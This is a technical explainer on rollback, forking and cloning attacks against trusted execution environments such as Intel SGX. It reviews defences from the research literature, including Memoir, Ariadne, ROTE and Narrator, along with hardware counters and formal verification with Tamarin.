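# Rollback Attacks on Trusted Execution Environments and the Protection of Stored State

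## What Trusted Hardware Protects and Why Old State Can Return

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated space that shields code and data from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. It lets people run a program on a machine they do not control, typically a rented cloud server, without having to trust its operator. Companies use TEEs to process private data, manage cryptographic keys and run AI models.

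Trusted hardware protects a program while it runs. Most programs also have to save data, such as an account balance, a list of keys or the number of wrong passwords so far, and they save it on the machine's disk. Encryption stops the machine's operator from reading or altering the saved data, but the operator can still keep an old copy and, after a restart, return it in place of the newest one. This is a rollback attack. The old copy is out of date but authentic, because the program itself wrote it with the right key. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a password checker. If the operator rolls back its state, a password that the user has since changed works again.

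### The host as adversary

Servers use two kinds of TEE. An enclave, as in Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects a single program. A confidential virtual machine, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Developers used to have to rewrite much of a program to run it in an enclave, whereas a confidential virtual machine runs programs unmodified. All the major cloud providers now support at least one type, according to *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025).

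The host is the untrusted machine outside the boundary, including its operating system, storage and operator. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, lists many parties that a TEE may have to keep out, including other applications, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), system administrators, the service provider, the infrastructure owner and anyone else with physical access.

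The host is an unusual adversary because the program depends on it for nearly everything except computation. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) describes a host that can start, stop and restart the protected program at any time and run several instances at once. In this model, every message to or from the program passes through the host, which can drop, reorder, alter or repeat it. The program loses its protected memory each time it stops, so it must save whatever it needs next time to the host's storage and read it back through the host.

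The usual assumption is that the host cannot break the processor's isolation, defeat standard cryptography or infer secrets from side channels such as timing and power consumption. Real TEEs have not always met this assumption, and *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) cites a long line of successful attacks on them. But stale storage is a problem even when the hardware works perfectly.

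### Isolation, attestation and sealing

Under the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, isolation consists of three guarantees, all concerning data in use. Outsiders cannot view data inside the TEE, they cannot add, remove or alter that data, and they cannot add, remove or alter the code. The Consortium lists rollback among the "grey areas" that some vendors consider in scope and others do not.

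A remote customer also needs to know that the isolation is in place. Through attestation, the hardware provides signed evidence of which code is running in a TEE. The customer sends a challenge, a new value generated for that exchange. The trusted hardware gathers measurements of the software, signs them together with the challenge, and returns the result. The customer then verifies the signature, compares the measurements with those of the program it expects, and checks that the reply contains its challenge, which rules out a replay of an earlier reply.

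The challenge shows that the evidence is new, but not that the program has loaded current data. According to Intel, the SGX measurement is a hash that the processor takes as it builds and initialises the enclave. An enclave that later opens last month's file therefore passes attestation just as one that opens today's does.

To protect stored state, a program in a TEE seals it, which means encrypting and authenticating it with a key that only the TEE can derive. The program then gives the result to the host to keep. An SGX processor derives this key from the enclave's identity and from secrets fused into the chip, one of which Intel does not know. The developer can tie the key to the enclave's exact code, so that only the same program on the same processor can open the file, or to the developer's identity, so that any enclave from that developer on that processor can open it.

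Intel's *Video Series* on SGX lists confidentiality, integrity and authenticity as the properties the encryption assures. It does not list freshness, the property that data is the latest version as well as authentic. When a developer posting as Sam5 asked on Intel's support forum whether sealed data had any guarantee of freshness, an Intel employee answered that the processor "does not directly provide such protection" and suggested a monotonic counter, which can only go up, in a separate Intel component.

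Other processors have the same gap. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes it in connected devices that use the open RISC-V design. *Chimera* (2026), a recovery scheme for groups of servers that must agree on a common record, still assumes that TEEs cannot guarantee that the state returned to them is the latest.

### Why an old copy passes every check

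Suppose a program has saved its state eight times, sealing each version with the key *k* to produce the files *c*₁ to *c*₈. After a restart, the host supplies one file, *c*. The program runs a check *V*(*k*, *c*), which succeeds if the holder of *k* made *c* and nobody has altered it since. The check succeeds for *c*₈. It also succeeds for *c*₃, and always will, because the result depends only on *k* and *c*, and writing *c*₈ changed neither *k* nor *c*₃. Digital signatures have the same limitation. No computation on the file and the key can determine whether the file is the latest, because that depends on whether a later one exists somewhere.

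Simple fixes still leave the program unable to tell whether a file is the latest one. A version number inside the file can identify it as version 3, but the program needs another way to learn that version 4 existed. A timestamp gives the file's age but not whether a newer file exists. If the key changes at every save, the current key must itself survive the restart and be protected against rollback.

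A better idea is to keep a digest of the latest file (a short cryptographic hash that identifies it) in the TEE's own memory. The program can then detect a rollback that happens while it is running, which Chu and colleagues call an online attack. To avoid detection, the host can crash the program before restoring an old file. The crash erases the digest, and the restarted program cannot tell this offline attack from an ordinary crash. Saving the digest to disk as well doesn't help, because the host can restore an old digest along with the old file.

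Defences against replay attacks do not help either. Parno and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by what happens to the recipient's state. In a replay, the attacker sends an old message to a recipient that has kept its state, so the recipient can check the message against a list of those it has already handled. A rollback returns the recipient's own state to an earlier version, including that list.

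### Ten guesses at a PIN

An enclave might guard a secret behind a four-digit PIN and lock after ten guesses. The messaging service Signal uses enclaves to limit guesses at the PINs with which users recover their keys, and Connell and colleagues report a deployment to millions of people. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so if the user picked one at random, an attacker with ten different guesses has a 10/10,000, or 0.1%, chance of finding it.

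Now suppose that the enclave seals its guess count to the host's disk, and that the host is the attacker. The host copies the sealed file while the count is zero. It enters ten guesses, the count reaches ten, and the enclave locks. The host stops the enclave, puts the copy back and restarts it. The enclave opens the file, finds it authentic, reads a count of zero and allows ten more guesses. After *r* restores the attacker has had 10(*r* + 1) guesses, so the probability of success is

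*P*(*r*) = min(1, 10(*r* + 1) / 10,000).

With 999 restores, the attacker gets 1,000 batches of ten guesses, enough to try every four-digit PIN. The attack is then certain to succeed, and on average it does so about halfway through. A six-digit PIN only multiplies the work by a hundred. Throughout the attack, the enclave executes its code correctly and the host learns no key.

In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) restored old state on a real device, though it was a phone and not a TEE. The iPhone 5c combines the passcode with a secret built into its main chip, so an attacker has to make every guess on the phone itself. The phone imposes growing delays after repeated errors, and its owner can set it to erase everything after ten. Skorobogatov unsoldered the memory chip, copied it, entered six wrong passcodes, then wrote the copy back and had six more guesses.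 The director of the FBI had told reporters in March of that year that this technique did not work. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all four-digit codes would take at most 1,667 rewrites, or about 40 hours. Preparing duplicate chips in advance would halve the time. The parts cost less than 100 dollars.

For six-digit codes, the method would have needed over 160,000 rewrites, which would very likely have worn out the phone's memory. Wear is much less of a concern for a host that copies small files on a server's disk.

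### Forking and cloning

The host can also mount a forking attack, in which it makes a protected program continue along two or more conflicting histories and shows them to different clients. One client might see a payment that is missing from the history shown to another. If only one instance of the program can run at a time, the host has to switch it back and forth between saved states, and Brandenburger and colleagues observe that every such fork involves at least one rollback.

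A host can achieve the same result without any old state by cloning, which means running several copies of one protected program at once. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGX rules out some versions of this. The hardware prevents the host from copying an enclave's live memory, and because sealing keys differ from chip to chip, a file sealed on one machine will not open on another. But the host can start as many enclaves with the same code on one machine as its resources allow. They all derive the same sealing key, and SGX has no mechanism for telling them apart. In the PIN example, the host could start 1,000 copies from the current file and make ten guesses against each.

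Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 of them open to cloning. Seven of the 14 never seal any state, so rollback attacks don't apply to them. Several of these are in-memory databases, where the host can send two customers to separate copies so that neither sees the other's updates. Three more of the 14 had monotonic counters that stopped rollback but not cloning. The sample came from curated lists of projects and excluded those without documentation, so the proportion is a poor guide to software in general. The findings are still good evidence that developers who protect against rollback may leave their applications open to forking.

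### State continuity

Parno and colleagues named the missing guarantee state continuity: a program resumes after an interruption from the latest state it committed, or not at all. The paper on *Ariadne*, a protocol for a single machine, divides it into three requirements:

1. An attacker cannot pass off stale state as fresh.
2. Once a program has accepted an input, it continues on that input or never advances.
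3. An unexpected loss of power never leaves the system in a state from which it cannot resume.

Without the second, the host can get an uncounted guess even if the program never accepts stale state. The host enters 0000, learns that the guess is wrong and cuts the power before the new count reaches the disk. The newest file still holds the old count, so the restarted program correctly loads it, and the host enters 0001. Entering 0000 again would have been harmless, because the host would have learned only what it already knew.

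Chu and colleagues find the same problem in their own sample program, which forces its guess count to disk before it compares the PINs. If the line that does this is removed, the host can get around the guess limit with well-timed crashes, without tampering with the disk. They do not count this as a rollback attack, and rollback protection would not prevent it.

The third requirement can conflict with the first. Suppose a component outside the host's control records version 8 as the latest, and the power fails before version 8 is written to disk. Only version 7 exists, and the program must refuse it at every start because the record shows that it is stale. An ordinary power cut can therefore lock the owner out permanently.

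A program that meets all three requirements may still fail to recover from an attack. Chu and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of protection. Under rollback detection, the program never runs on stale state, but it may lose its data and be unable to continue, which makes the attack a denial of service. Under rollback resistance, the program also recovers to a state it could have recovered to without the attack. Detection requires only a trustworthy record of which version is the latest, while resistance requires the version itself, so there must be another copy elsewhere if the host deletes every copy on its own disk. Ariadne's third requirement does not ensure this, because it covers loss of power and not a host that erases files.

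### Where to keep the record of the latest version

Any defence needs a state continuity module, a component that records which state is the latest and that the host cannot roll back. The module can be in the same machine, as a counter or a small amount of permanent memory protected by the hardware. The program then does not depend on anyone else, but it is tied to one computer, which is a problem for cloud services because they move work between servers. The hardware must also include such a component, and Briongos and colleagues note that SGX in the cloud has no hardware monotonic counters.

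Other machines can keep the record instead. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) starts from the view that a single platform cannot prevent rollback efficiently but that several can assist one another. This approach requires network traffic and an assumption about how many of those machines the attacker can control or interrupt. Connell and colleagues describe how Signal keeps guess counts only in enclave memory, never on disk, with copies in several enclaves so that the failure of one does not lose them.

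The third place is with the clients, who can keep evidence of what they last saw. This needs no special hardware beyond the TEE, but clients who do not communicate with each other cannot detect that the host has split them into groups with different histories.

The host can still refuse to run the program, wherever the record is stored. Parno and colleagues leave denial of service out of their model because the adversary could always switch the computer off, and the Confidential Computing Consortium likewise treats attacks on availability as outside the scope of current TEEs. Copies elsewhere help only if someone else is willing to run them. No protocol can guarantee availability against the host it runs on, so the definition of state continuity has to end with "or not at all".

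## Memoir and Ariadne: Protecting State on One Machine

The obvious defence on a single machine is a monotonic counter. The program writes the counter's value into its state at every save, and after a restart it accepts only a file whose number matches the counter. If the host returns version 3 when the counter is at 8, the program refuses it. But every save then requires two writes, one to the counter and one to the disk, and the power can fail between them. The host can also cut the power on purpose, so the program has to be safe no matter when a crash happens.

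### How a crash defeats both orders of writing

Suppose the PIN checker has saved version 7, its counter is at 7, and a new guess arrives. If the program advances the counter first and the power fails before version 8 reaches the disk, the program is permanently locked out. The counter cannot go back to 7, and only the program can seal a file numbered 8, which it will not do without a valid state to start from.

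If the program saves first, a crash between the two writes leaves version 8 on the disk and the counter at 7. To survive that, the program has to accept a file one step ahead of the counter as well as one that matches it. The host can then choose between them:

1. The host copies version 7 and enters 0000.
2. The program seals version 8, which includes the higher guess count, and replies that the guess is wrong.
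3. The host cuts the power before the counter moves.
4. It restores version 7, which still matches the counter, and enters 0001.

The host can still try every PIN if the program withholds its reply until the counter has advanced. The program must then save the reply in version 8, or a crash just after the counter advances would lose it. So the host enters 0000, crashes the program as soon as the file is on the disk, returns to version 7, enters 0001, and repeats this until it has 10,000 files numbered 8, one for each PIN. It then lets the counter advance once and loads the files in turn. Each file matches the counter, so the program releases the reply stored in it, and each file records only one guess.

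Parno and colleagues considered a stricter scheme. Instead of a number, protected memory holds a hash of one exact encrypted state and reply, so only one file can be current. The host first asks for a tentative result, which the program returns encrypted, and then asks the program to commit it. However, the host can see how long the tentative step took and how large the result is. If either differs between right and wrong guesses, the host can learn whether a guess was right and then decline to commit.

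### Memoir's hash chain of inputs

Memoir, the system that Parno and colleagues built, commits to the input before the program acts on it. A small protected non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, holds a hash of every input so far:

*h*₀ = 0, *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ∥ *x*ₙ).

Here *H* is a secure hash function, *x*ₙ is the *n*th input and ∥ joins two pieces of data. The hash stays 20 bytes however long the history grows. Finding two different histories with the same hash is infeasible, so *h*ₙ identifies the whole sequence of inputs, in order. Each sealed state *S*ₙ contains the hash of the inputs that led to it.

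Memoir handles an input in five steps:

1. Software on the host writes *x*ₙ to the disk, next to the previous state *S*ₙ₋₁.
2. The protected program loads *S*ₙ₋₁ and checks that its hash equals the one in protected memory.
3. The program replaces the hash in protected memory with *h*ₙ.
4. It processes *x*ₙ, seals the new state *S*ₙ, and gives the state and the reply to the host.
5. The host writes *S*ₙ to the disk and delivers the reply.

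Suppose that the eighth input is the guess 0000. What happens after a crash depends on when the power failed:

| Power fails | Protected memory | Disk | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | *h*₇ | *S*₇ and 0000 | The program has not acted on the guess, so the host may enter any other |
| After step 3 | *h*₈ | *S*₇ and 0000 | The program accepts only 0000 |
| After step 5 | *h*₈ | *S*₈ | The program continues from *S*₈ |

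The second row shows the case that a counter cannot handle. The state the program expects, *S*₈, does not exist, so the host supplies *S*₇ and the input it says came next. The program computes *H*(*h*₇ ∥ input) and compares the result with *h*₈. The guess 0000 matches, so the program processes it again and produces the missing state and reply. Any other guess fails the comparison. An honest host can always recover because it saved the input first. A dishonest host gets only the reply to an input it has already submitted.

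Step 3 has to come before step 4 because the program's running time can reveal its result before it finishes. Suppose the program takes longer to reject a wrong guess than to accept a right one. The host could wait just longer than a right guess would take, conclude that the guess was wrong and cut the power. If the program updated the hash only after checking the guess, the host could then enter a different guess as though the first had never happened.

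Parno and colleagues call their guarantee rollback resistance, but under Chu and colleagues' definitions it is rollback detection with crash recovery. A host that erases *S*₇ and every later state destroys the data, because the 20-byte hash can identify a state but not reconstruct it.

### Why the program must be deterministic

Processing an input twice is harmless only if the program is deterministic, meaning that the same state and input always produce the same new state and reply.

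One of the three applications that Parno and colleagues built answers statistical queries about a private database and adds random noise to each answer, so that nobody can work out an individual's record. It also limits the total number of queries, because averaging many noisy answers removes the noise. If the program drew new, independent noise on every replay, the host could crash it after each answer and repeat the query. After *m* replays, the error of the average would shrink by a factor of √*m*, while the program would have counted only one query.

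Memoir gets its random numbers from a generator whose secret seed is part of the sealed state, so a replay produces the same numbers. The time of day is part of the input, signed by a trusted clock if necessary. A replay must also encrypt the state in the same way. The encryption needs a starting value that the program must not use for two different states. Memoir draws this value from the same generator, and a replay can safely reuse it because the state is exactly the same.

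Memoir supports only single-threaded programs. When several threads run at once, the result can depend on which goes first, and a list of inputs does not record that order. Parno and colleagues expected most protected programs to be small and single-threaded, and pointed to existing techniques for making multithreaded ones deterministic. The restriction matters more now than it did in 2011 because whole databases now run inside TEEs.

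Memoir assumes that the protected program may leave memory after each request. A program that stays in memory, as SGX enclaves can, does not have to save its full state after each one. For example, it could save after every hundredth request, and the host would keep the list of inputs since then. After a crash, the program hashes the list, starting from the hash in the saved state, and replays the inputs only if the result equals the protected value. MammothDP, a later system for training models, reuses Memoir's design.

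### Writing less to protected memory

Memoir still writes to protected memory at every input. Parno and colleagues used the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip found in many PCs. The TPM specification at the time required only 1,280 bytes of non-volatile memory, which they expected to last for about 100,000 writes. At one write per second, the memory would reach that limit in less than 28 hours.

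Memoir also added a noticeable delay. On the test PC, starting the protected program took about 50 milliseconds, and encrypting and authenticating the state took another 7. Memoir's protection added 76 milliseconds to that, 43 to force the input to disk and 33 to write the hash to the TPM.

A variant, Memoir-Opt, moves the frequent updates to one of the TPM's volatile registers. Software can change such a register only by extending it, which replaces its value *p* with a hash of *p* and some new value. A reboot resets it to zero. The record becomes a pair (*n*, *p*), with *n* in non-volatile memory and *p* in the register. Each input *x* changes only *p*:

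*p* ← *H*(*p* ∥ *H*(secret ∥ *x*)).

Before a shutdown, a checkpoint routine replaces *n* with *H*(*n* ∥ *p*), and the reboot clears *p*.

A guard bit and the secret in the formula stop two attacks. In the first, the host cuts the power without running the checkpoint. The register returns to zero while *n* keeps its old value, so the pair matches the state from the last start-up. To prevent this, the program sets the guard bit in non-volatile memory at the first input, and the checkpoint clears it. If the program finds the bit set and the register at zero, it refuses to run. In the second attack, the host resets the machine and tries to reproduce an old value of *p* by extending the register with the first few inputs of the previous session. It cannot do this without the secret, which only the protected program holds.

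Memoir-Opt writes to non-volatile memory twice per boot, so at one boot a day the memory would last more than 136 years. It also saves 17 of the 76 milliseconds. However, a sudden power cut leaves the guard bit set and permanently locks the program out, so the machine needs a backup power supply that gives enough warning for the checkpoint to run. Parno and colleagues built and timed the checkpoint routine but not the firmware that would trigger it, so they did not show that this variant survives a real power failure.

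*Ariadne*, which Raoul Strackx and Frank Piessens published in 2016, reduces the number of bits that each write changes. Each update must change at least one bit of protected memory, because after a restart the program has only that memory and whatever the host supplies. If an update left protected memory unchanged, the host could supply the old file, and the program would be in the same position as before the update and would have to accept the file again. Memoir-Opt also meets this minimum, but it makes the change in a volatile register and relies on a warning before the power goes out.

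*Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs* (Jangid, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Ariadne flips only one bit per write, the minimum, by counting in a Gray code. A Gray code orders the binary numbers so that each differs from the next in exactly one place. With three bits, the order is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. An ordinary binary counter flips about two bits per step on average over a long run, but some steps flip more. Going from 7 to 8, for example, changes 0111 to 1000, which flips four. Memoir flips far more bits, since a new 160-bit hash differs from the old one in about 80 places.

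How much this extends the memory's life depends on the hardware. In the sequence above, the last bit takes half of all the flips, so it would wear out first, although other Gray codes spread the flips more evenly. Many kinds of flash memory erase whole blocks at a time, so the number of bits that change matters much less there.

A counter also holds less information than Memoir's hash, because it records the number of updates but not the inputs. The program can seal the next input with the current state, under the next number, before it advances the counter. But the host could crash the program repeatedly and collect several files with that number, each with a different input. Ariadne's second requirement, that a program continues on an input it has accepted or never advances, rules this out, so a counter scheme must make all but one of the files useless. It could do this by skipping a number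 after each restart. If the program saves its unchanged state as version 9 and the counter then jumps from 7 to 9 in a single step, any files that the host collected under number 8 will never match the counter.

### The limits of real counters

These protocols need memory or a counter that the host cannot reset, and the hardware for this has been slow, fragile or missing. The TPM specification required chips to sustain only one counter increment every five seconds. Of the three chips that Parno and colleagues tested, one allowed an increment every 3.55 seconds and another every 4.12 seconds. The third had no apparent rate limit, so its counter could run out.

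Matetic and colleagues measured Intel's SGX counters as part of their work on ROTE, a protocol that uses other machines instead. An increment took 80 to 250 milliseconds and a read 60 to 140, and the memory wore out after about a million writes. An enclave could therefore save at most about 12 times a second, and saving continuously would wear out the counter within one to three days. These limits are acceptable for a PIN checker but not for a busy database.

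Intel had offered the counter for this purpose and lists "replay protection of offline storage" first among its uses. The counter ran in a security processor in the machine's chipset, the Converged Security and Management Engine, and enclaves reached it through a special Intel enclave. But Intel notes that server hardware has no such enclave. Intel also removed the service from all Linux platforms, including laptops and desktops, beginning with version 2.9 of its development kit, according to its *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support article last reviewed in August 2021.

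Mohit Kumar Jangid, the lead author of the verification paper, asked on Intel's support forum why Intel had removed the counters. An employee replied that Intel had withdrawn the service everywhere because servers, the biggest market for SGX, do not ship with the security processor, and confirmed that security problems were not the reason.

"Everywhere" conflicts with the 2021 article, in which Intel still listed the counters as supported on Windows 10. The difference will soon matter little, because in release notes of August 2026 Intel (2026) expected to end updates for the Windows versions of the SGX development kit and platform software by the end of the year. Remote customers have also lost a way to check whether a machine's counter service is genuine and up to date, even where the counters still work. Intel's attestation service used to report this, but Intel shut it down on 2 April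 2025, according to its notice *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID*. SGX counters are therefore no longer a good basis for new projects.

Intel has suggested two substitutes. The support article mentions that some cloud providers use a TPM for counters. This can work, but the forum employee pointed out that SGX never had a secure path to a TPM. Messages between the two pass through the host, which can forge the TPM's replies unless the enclave authenticates them. The employee instead suggested fetching the time from a trusted server and treating a counter as a kind of trusted time. This does not solve the problem, because an enclave that knows the correct time still cannot tell whether a newer file exists. A trusted server could solve it by storing the latest version number, but the protection would then depend on a second machine.

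Phones are better equipped because the flash storage in most of them includes a replay-protected memory block, a small area that accepts only authenticated writes. The manufacturer gives the storage chip and the phone's TEE a shared secret key, which nobody can change afterwards. The chip counts the writes to this area. To write, the TEE sends the data, the current count and an authentication code that it computes with the key. The chip checks all three and increases the count, so an old command fails if the host sends it again. To read, the TEE sends a random number, which the chip includes in its authenticated reply, so the host cannot pass off an earlier reply as new.

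The block holds only a few megabytes, so a program with a large state has to keep most of it in ordinary storage and only a digest or version number in the block. The program then has to make two separate writes, which brings back the ordering problem. Although the host cannot roll back the block, the program still needs a protocol such as Memoir's to use it safely.

### Formal verification of enclave programs

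The failures above depend on exactly when a crash happens, so testing can easily miss them. Parno and colleagues therefore wrote formal proofs, 5,816 steps long, and had a computer check them. They specified an ideal service in which each request starts from the most recent state. They then proved that every sequence of steps in Memoir corresponds to a legal sequence in the ideal service, even when the host can restart the machine and supply almost any data. The proofs cover the design for any deterministic program, but not the code that implements the design or programs that use counters in some other way.

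Jangid and colleagues examined programs of that second kind with Tamarin, a tool for verifying cryptographic protocols. The user describes a protocol as a set of rules and the desired property as a logical formula. Tamarin searches for a sequence of steps that violates the property and either produces one or proves that none exists. In Tamarin's model, an attacker controls the network and can block, reorder, alter and replay messages, but cannot break the cryptography. Jangid and colleagues observed that a host has much the same power over an enclave. They modeled sealing a file as sending it over a public channel, and the attacker can later deliver it in place of another file.

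They also used a broader definition of state continuity, which requires an enclave to always run on the expected state, even when several of its threads change the same data at once. They found problems in many open-source SGX applications and modelled three. They chose these three to represent different kinds of state, so the sample does not show how common such flaws are.

The first was Hyperledger Sawtooth, a blockchain framework. In one of its modes, each participant's enclave picks a random waiting time and issues a certificate once that time has passed, and the participant with the shortest wait adds the next block. A hardware counter was meant to limit each wait to one certificate. The enclave recorded the counter's value when the wait began. When the wait ended, it checked that the value had not changed, issued the certificate and only then advanced the counter. Tamarin found in 78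 seconds that the host can run two enclave processes that both check the counter before either advances it, and so obtain two certificates from one wait.

Sawtooth's developers fixed this by advancing the counter before issuing the certificate, and Tamarin proved the new version correct in 25 seconds. Advancing the counter first can lock a program out after a crash, but here a participant that crashes between the two steps only loses one certificate and starts a new wait.

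The second program, SGXEnabledAccess, lets a service process personal data, such as a patient's vital signs, for as long as the patient allows it. The patient's device regularly sends numbered messages to renew the permission, and the enclave keeps the highest number so far in its memory. For each message, the enclave checks that the number is higher than the stored one and then stores it. The host can give the same message to two threads and pause both between the check and the store, so that both accept it. A service could use this to prolong its access with an old permission. Tamarin found the attack in seven seconds. The repair was a lock that lets only one thread at a time check and store, and proving this repair correct took just over two hours.

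The third program, BI-SGX, stores encrypted medical data for researchers, who request records by number. The list that matched numbers to records was kept outside the sealed files, in a database the host controlled. The host could therefore return the same record for two different numbers, and the enclave would accept it as authentic both times. Jangid and colleagues put each record's number inside the sealed record and had the enclave check that it matched the number requested. They then proved that requests for different numbers always return different data.

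None of these attacks requires a crash. Sawtooth's counter worked as designed, but the program read and advanced it at the wrong times. Even when a counter is sound, someone therefore has to check how the program uses it.

Tamarin can do this only for a model written by hand. The three models were 250 to 450 lines long and left out parts of the programs, including the actual waiting in Sawtooth. A proof can therefore miss a flaw in code that the model simplifies. How the model divides the work into rules matters especially, because Tamarin treats each rule as a single uninterrupted step. If the model of SGXEnabledAccess had put the check and the store in one rule, there would have been no gap between them, and Tamarin would have missed the attack.

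Tamarin also needs expert help. Jangid and colleagues had to supply two to five intermediate results for each program, and for some models Tamarin never finishes. They left out side channels, which Memoir's ordering of steps partly addresses. Their Sawtooth proof also assumes a working hardware counter, which Intel no longer provides on Linux.

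## ROTE and LCM: Letting Other Machines or Clients Remember the Latest Version

A cloud server with SGX has no hardware counter for its enclaves, but other SGX servers in the data centre, or the users' own computers, can store the number of the latest version. The host cannot roll that record back by restoring a file on its own disk. It can still delay or block the messages that carry the record, and in a cloud the same operator may control every server involved.

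### How ROTE stores counters

ROTE, a 2017 protocol by Matetic and colleagues, is designed to defend against such an operator. The attacker controls the software on every machine and the network between them, can restart enclaves at will, and may have broken the SGX protection on a few machines. Each machine runs one ROTE enclave as a service for all its applications. The enclave keeps the applications' counters and also acts as a helper, storing one counter for each of the other machines.

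ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to set up the group of machines, as Niu, Peng and colleagues point out in *Narrator* (2022), which describes a later system of similar design. Attestation can show that each machine runs genuine ROTE code, but not that the group is the only one. If the host could set up a second group from the same code, with every counter at zero, it could connect an application to whichever group suited it. Narrator replaces the administrator with a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party can rewrite. Each enclave derives an identifier from its sealing key and registers it there before starting work. A second copy on the same processor derives the same identifier, so it cannot register. Niu and colleagues did not build this step or include it in their measurements.

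Once the group exists, an application saves version 8 as follows:

1. The application asks the ROTE enclave on its own machine to advance its counter to 8.
2. The ROTE enclave updates its table of applications and advances its own counter, which covers the whole table.
3. It signs its new counter value and sends it to the helpers.
4. Each helper stores the value in memory and returns an echo.
5. When enough echoes have arrived, the ROTE enclave sends each one back to the helper it came from. The helper checks it and confirms.
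6. When enough confirmations have arrived, the ROTE enclave seals its table and replies to the application, which seals version 8 to the disk.

After a restart, the application opens the file that the host supplies and requests the current number from the local ROTE enclave. Before replying, the ROTE enclave collects its own counter from the helpers and checks that it holds the latest value. It cannot rely on its own memory because the host may be running two copies of it, one of them out of date. The application continues only if the number in its file matches the number it receives.

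This keeps out stale files, but the counter advances before the application saves, so a crash between the two steps can lock the application out, as it can with a hardware counter. Niu and colleagues therefore classify ROTE as lacking liveness, the ability to resume after an ordinary failure. Narrator avoids the lockout by using Memoir's order, with the helpers storing the hash. Like Memoir, it works only for deterministic programs.

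### How many helpers ROTE needs

Let *n* be the number of helpers, *f* the number whose SGX protection the attacker may have broken, and *u* the number that may fail to answer. Matetic and colleagues give the relation

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1.

It follows from the overlap between quorums. A quorum is the number of helpers, *q*, that must confirm an update or answer a read. The group has to work while *u* helpers are silent, so it can wait for at most *q* = *n* − *u* answers. The helpers that confirmed an update and those that answer a later read are two sets of size *q* out of the same *n*, so they have at least 2*q* − *n* members in common. Up to *f* of these may give false answers, and at least one must be honest:

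2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1.

Substituting *n* − *u* for *q* gives *n* ≥ *f* + 2*u* + 1. The smallest group that satisfies this has a quorum of *q* = *f* + *u* + 1.

| Broken (*f*) | Silent (*u*) | Helpers (*n*) | Quorum (*q*) | Least overlap of two quorums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

In the second row, the helpers are B, C, D and E. Machine A advances its counter to 8 while E is unreachable, so only B, C and D store the new value. Later, A restarts while B is unreachable, and C, D and E answer. E still has 7, and C may also report 7 if the attacker has broken it. D reports 8, and A takes the highest value, so it refuses version 7.

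A broken machine can also stop answering. The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2023) points out that *u* must therefore be at least *f* for the group to keep running, which raises the minimum to 3*f* + 1. The group in the third row of the table is smaller than this. If both broken helpers stop answering, only three of the five can answer, and the quorum is four. Applications then cannot save state or restart, although they still never accept stale state.

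Decentralized Thoughts also shows that no agreement protocol can work with fewer machines if the enclaves have no lasting memory and messages can take arbitrarily long. Suppose three machines must agree on a value, and the attacker can roll back the second. The attacker delays all messages between the first and the third. The second machine agrees on 1 with the first. The attacker then rolls it back to its starting state, and it agrees on 0 with the third. The first and third machines, both honest, now hold different values.

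Narrator needs only 2*f* + 1 machines, but its *f* counts only machines that are down or still restarting, and it assumes that nobody has broken SGX itself. Under that assumption, ROTE's own *f* is zero and its formula also gives 2*u* + 1. The smaller group also depends on preventing a restarted enclave from passing as the one it replaced.

### When a helper restarts

The helpers are also enclaves, and lose the contents of their memory when they restart. A restarted ROTE enclave agrees on new session keys with the others, opens its own sealed file, and requests the counters they hold. It compares the number in its file with the highest value the others hold for it, and uses their replies to rebuild its table of the group's counters.

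ROTE needs the second round of messages in step 5 because the host can restart helpers. Suppose ROTE used only the first round, with the same four helpers. The host delivers A's new value, 8, to B alone, and B echoes it. The host then restarts B and lets it receive replies only from C, D and E, which still have 7, so B returns to 7. The host does the same to C and then to D. A now has three echoes, which is a quorum, but all four helpers hold 7. The host can now restart A with version 7.

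The second round prevents B from confirming an echo that it sent before it restarted. The update completes only if three helpers each hold 8 continuously from their echo to their confirmation. All three therefore hold 8 when A begins returning the echoes, and a helper that restarts later can recover that value from the others.

ROTE uses new session keys to handle copies of an enclave. When a second ROTE enclave on the same machine joins the group, the first one's keys stop working. Decentralized Thoughts describes a general version in which each enclave picks a new key pair every time it starts and uses the public key as its identity. A restarted enclave then counts as a new member, which the group must admit.

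Matetic and colleagues concluded that an attacker could violate integrity only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. But Niu and colleagues found that a host can misuse ROTE's restart procedure to create two groups that run in parallel, which allows both rollback and forking. Narrator prevents this by requiring an enclave to check that it still belongs to the group before it agrees keys with a newcomer. The enclave needs replies from at least *f* other members. Together with the enclave itself, that makes at least *f* + 1 out of 2*f* + 1, and two separate groups cannot both have a majority. ROTE's original guarantee should not be relied on without a similar repair.

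Even the repaired design has to stop if too many machines restart at once, such as in a power cut that affects the whole data centre. In Narrator, if more than *f* enclaves are down, none of them can complete the restart procedure. The group stays safe, but its applications cannot resume. Putting the machines in different places reduces this risk but makes every update slower.

### The speed of ROTE

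An update takes at least two network round trips. Matetic and colleagues measured an overhead of 1 to 2 milliseconds in groups of two to four machines on a local network. They also simulated local groups of up to 20 machines and plotted the delays on an axis that ends at 3.2 milliseconds. For groups spread over distant locations, the axis runs from 200 to 1,400 milliseconds.

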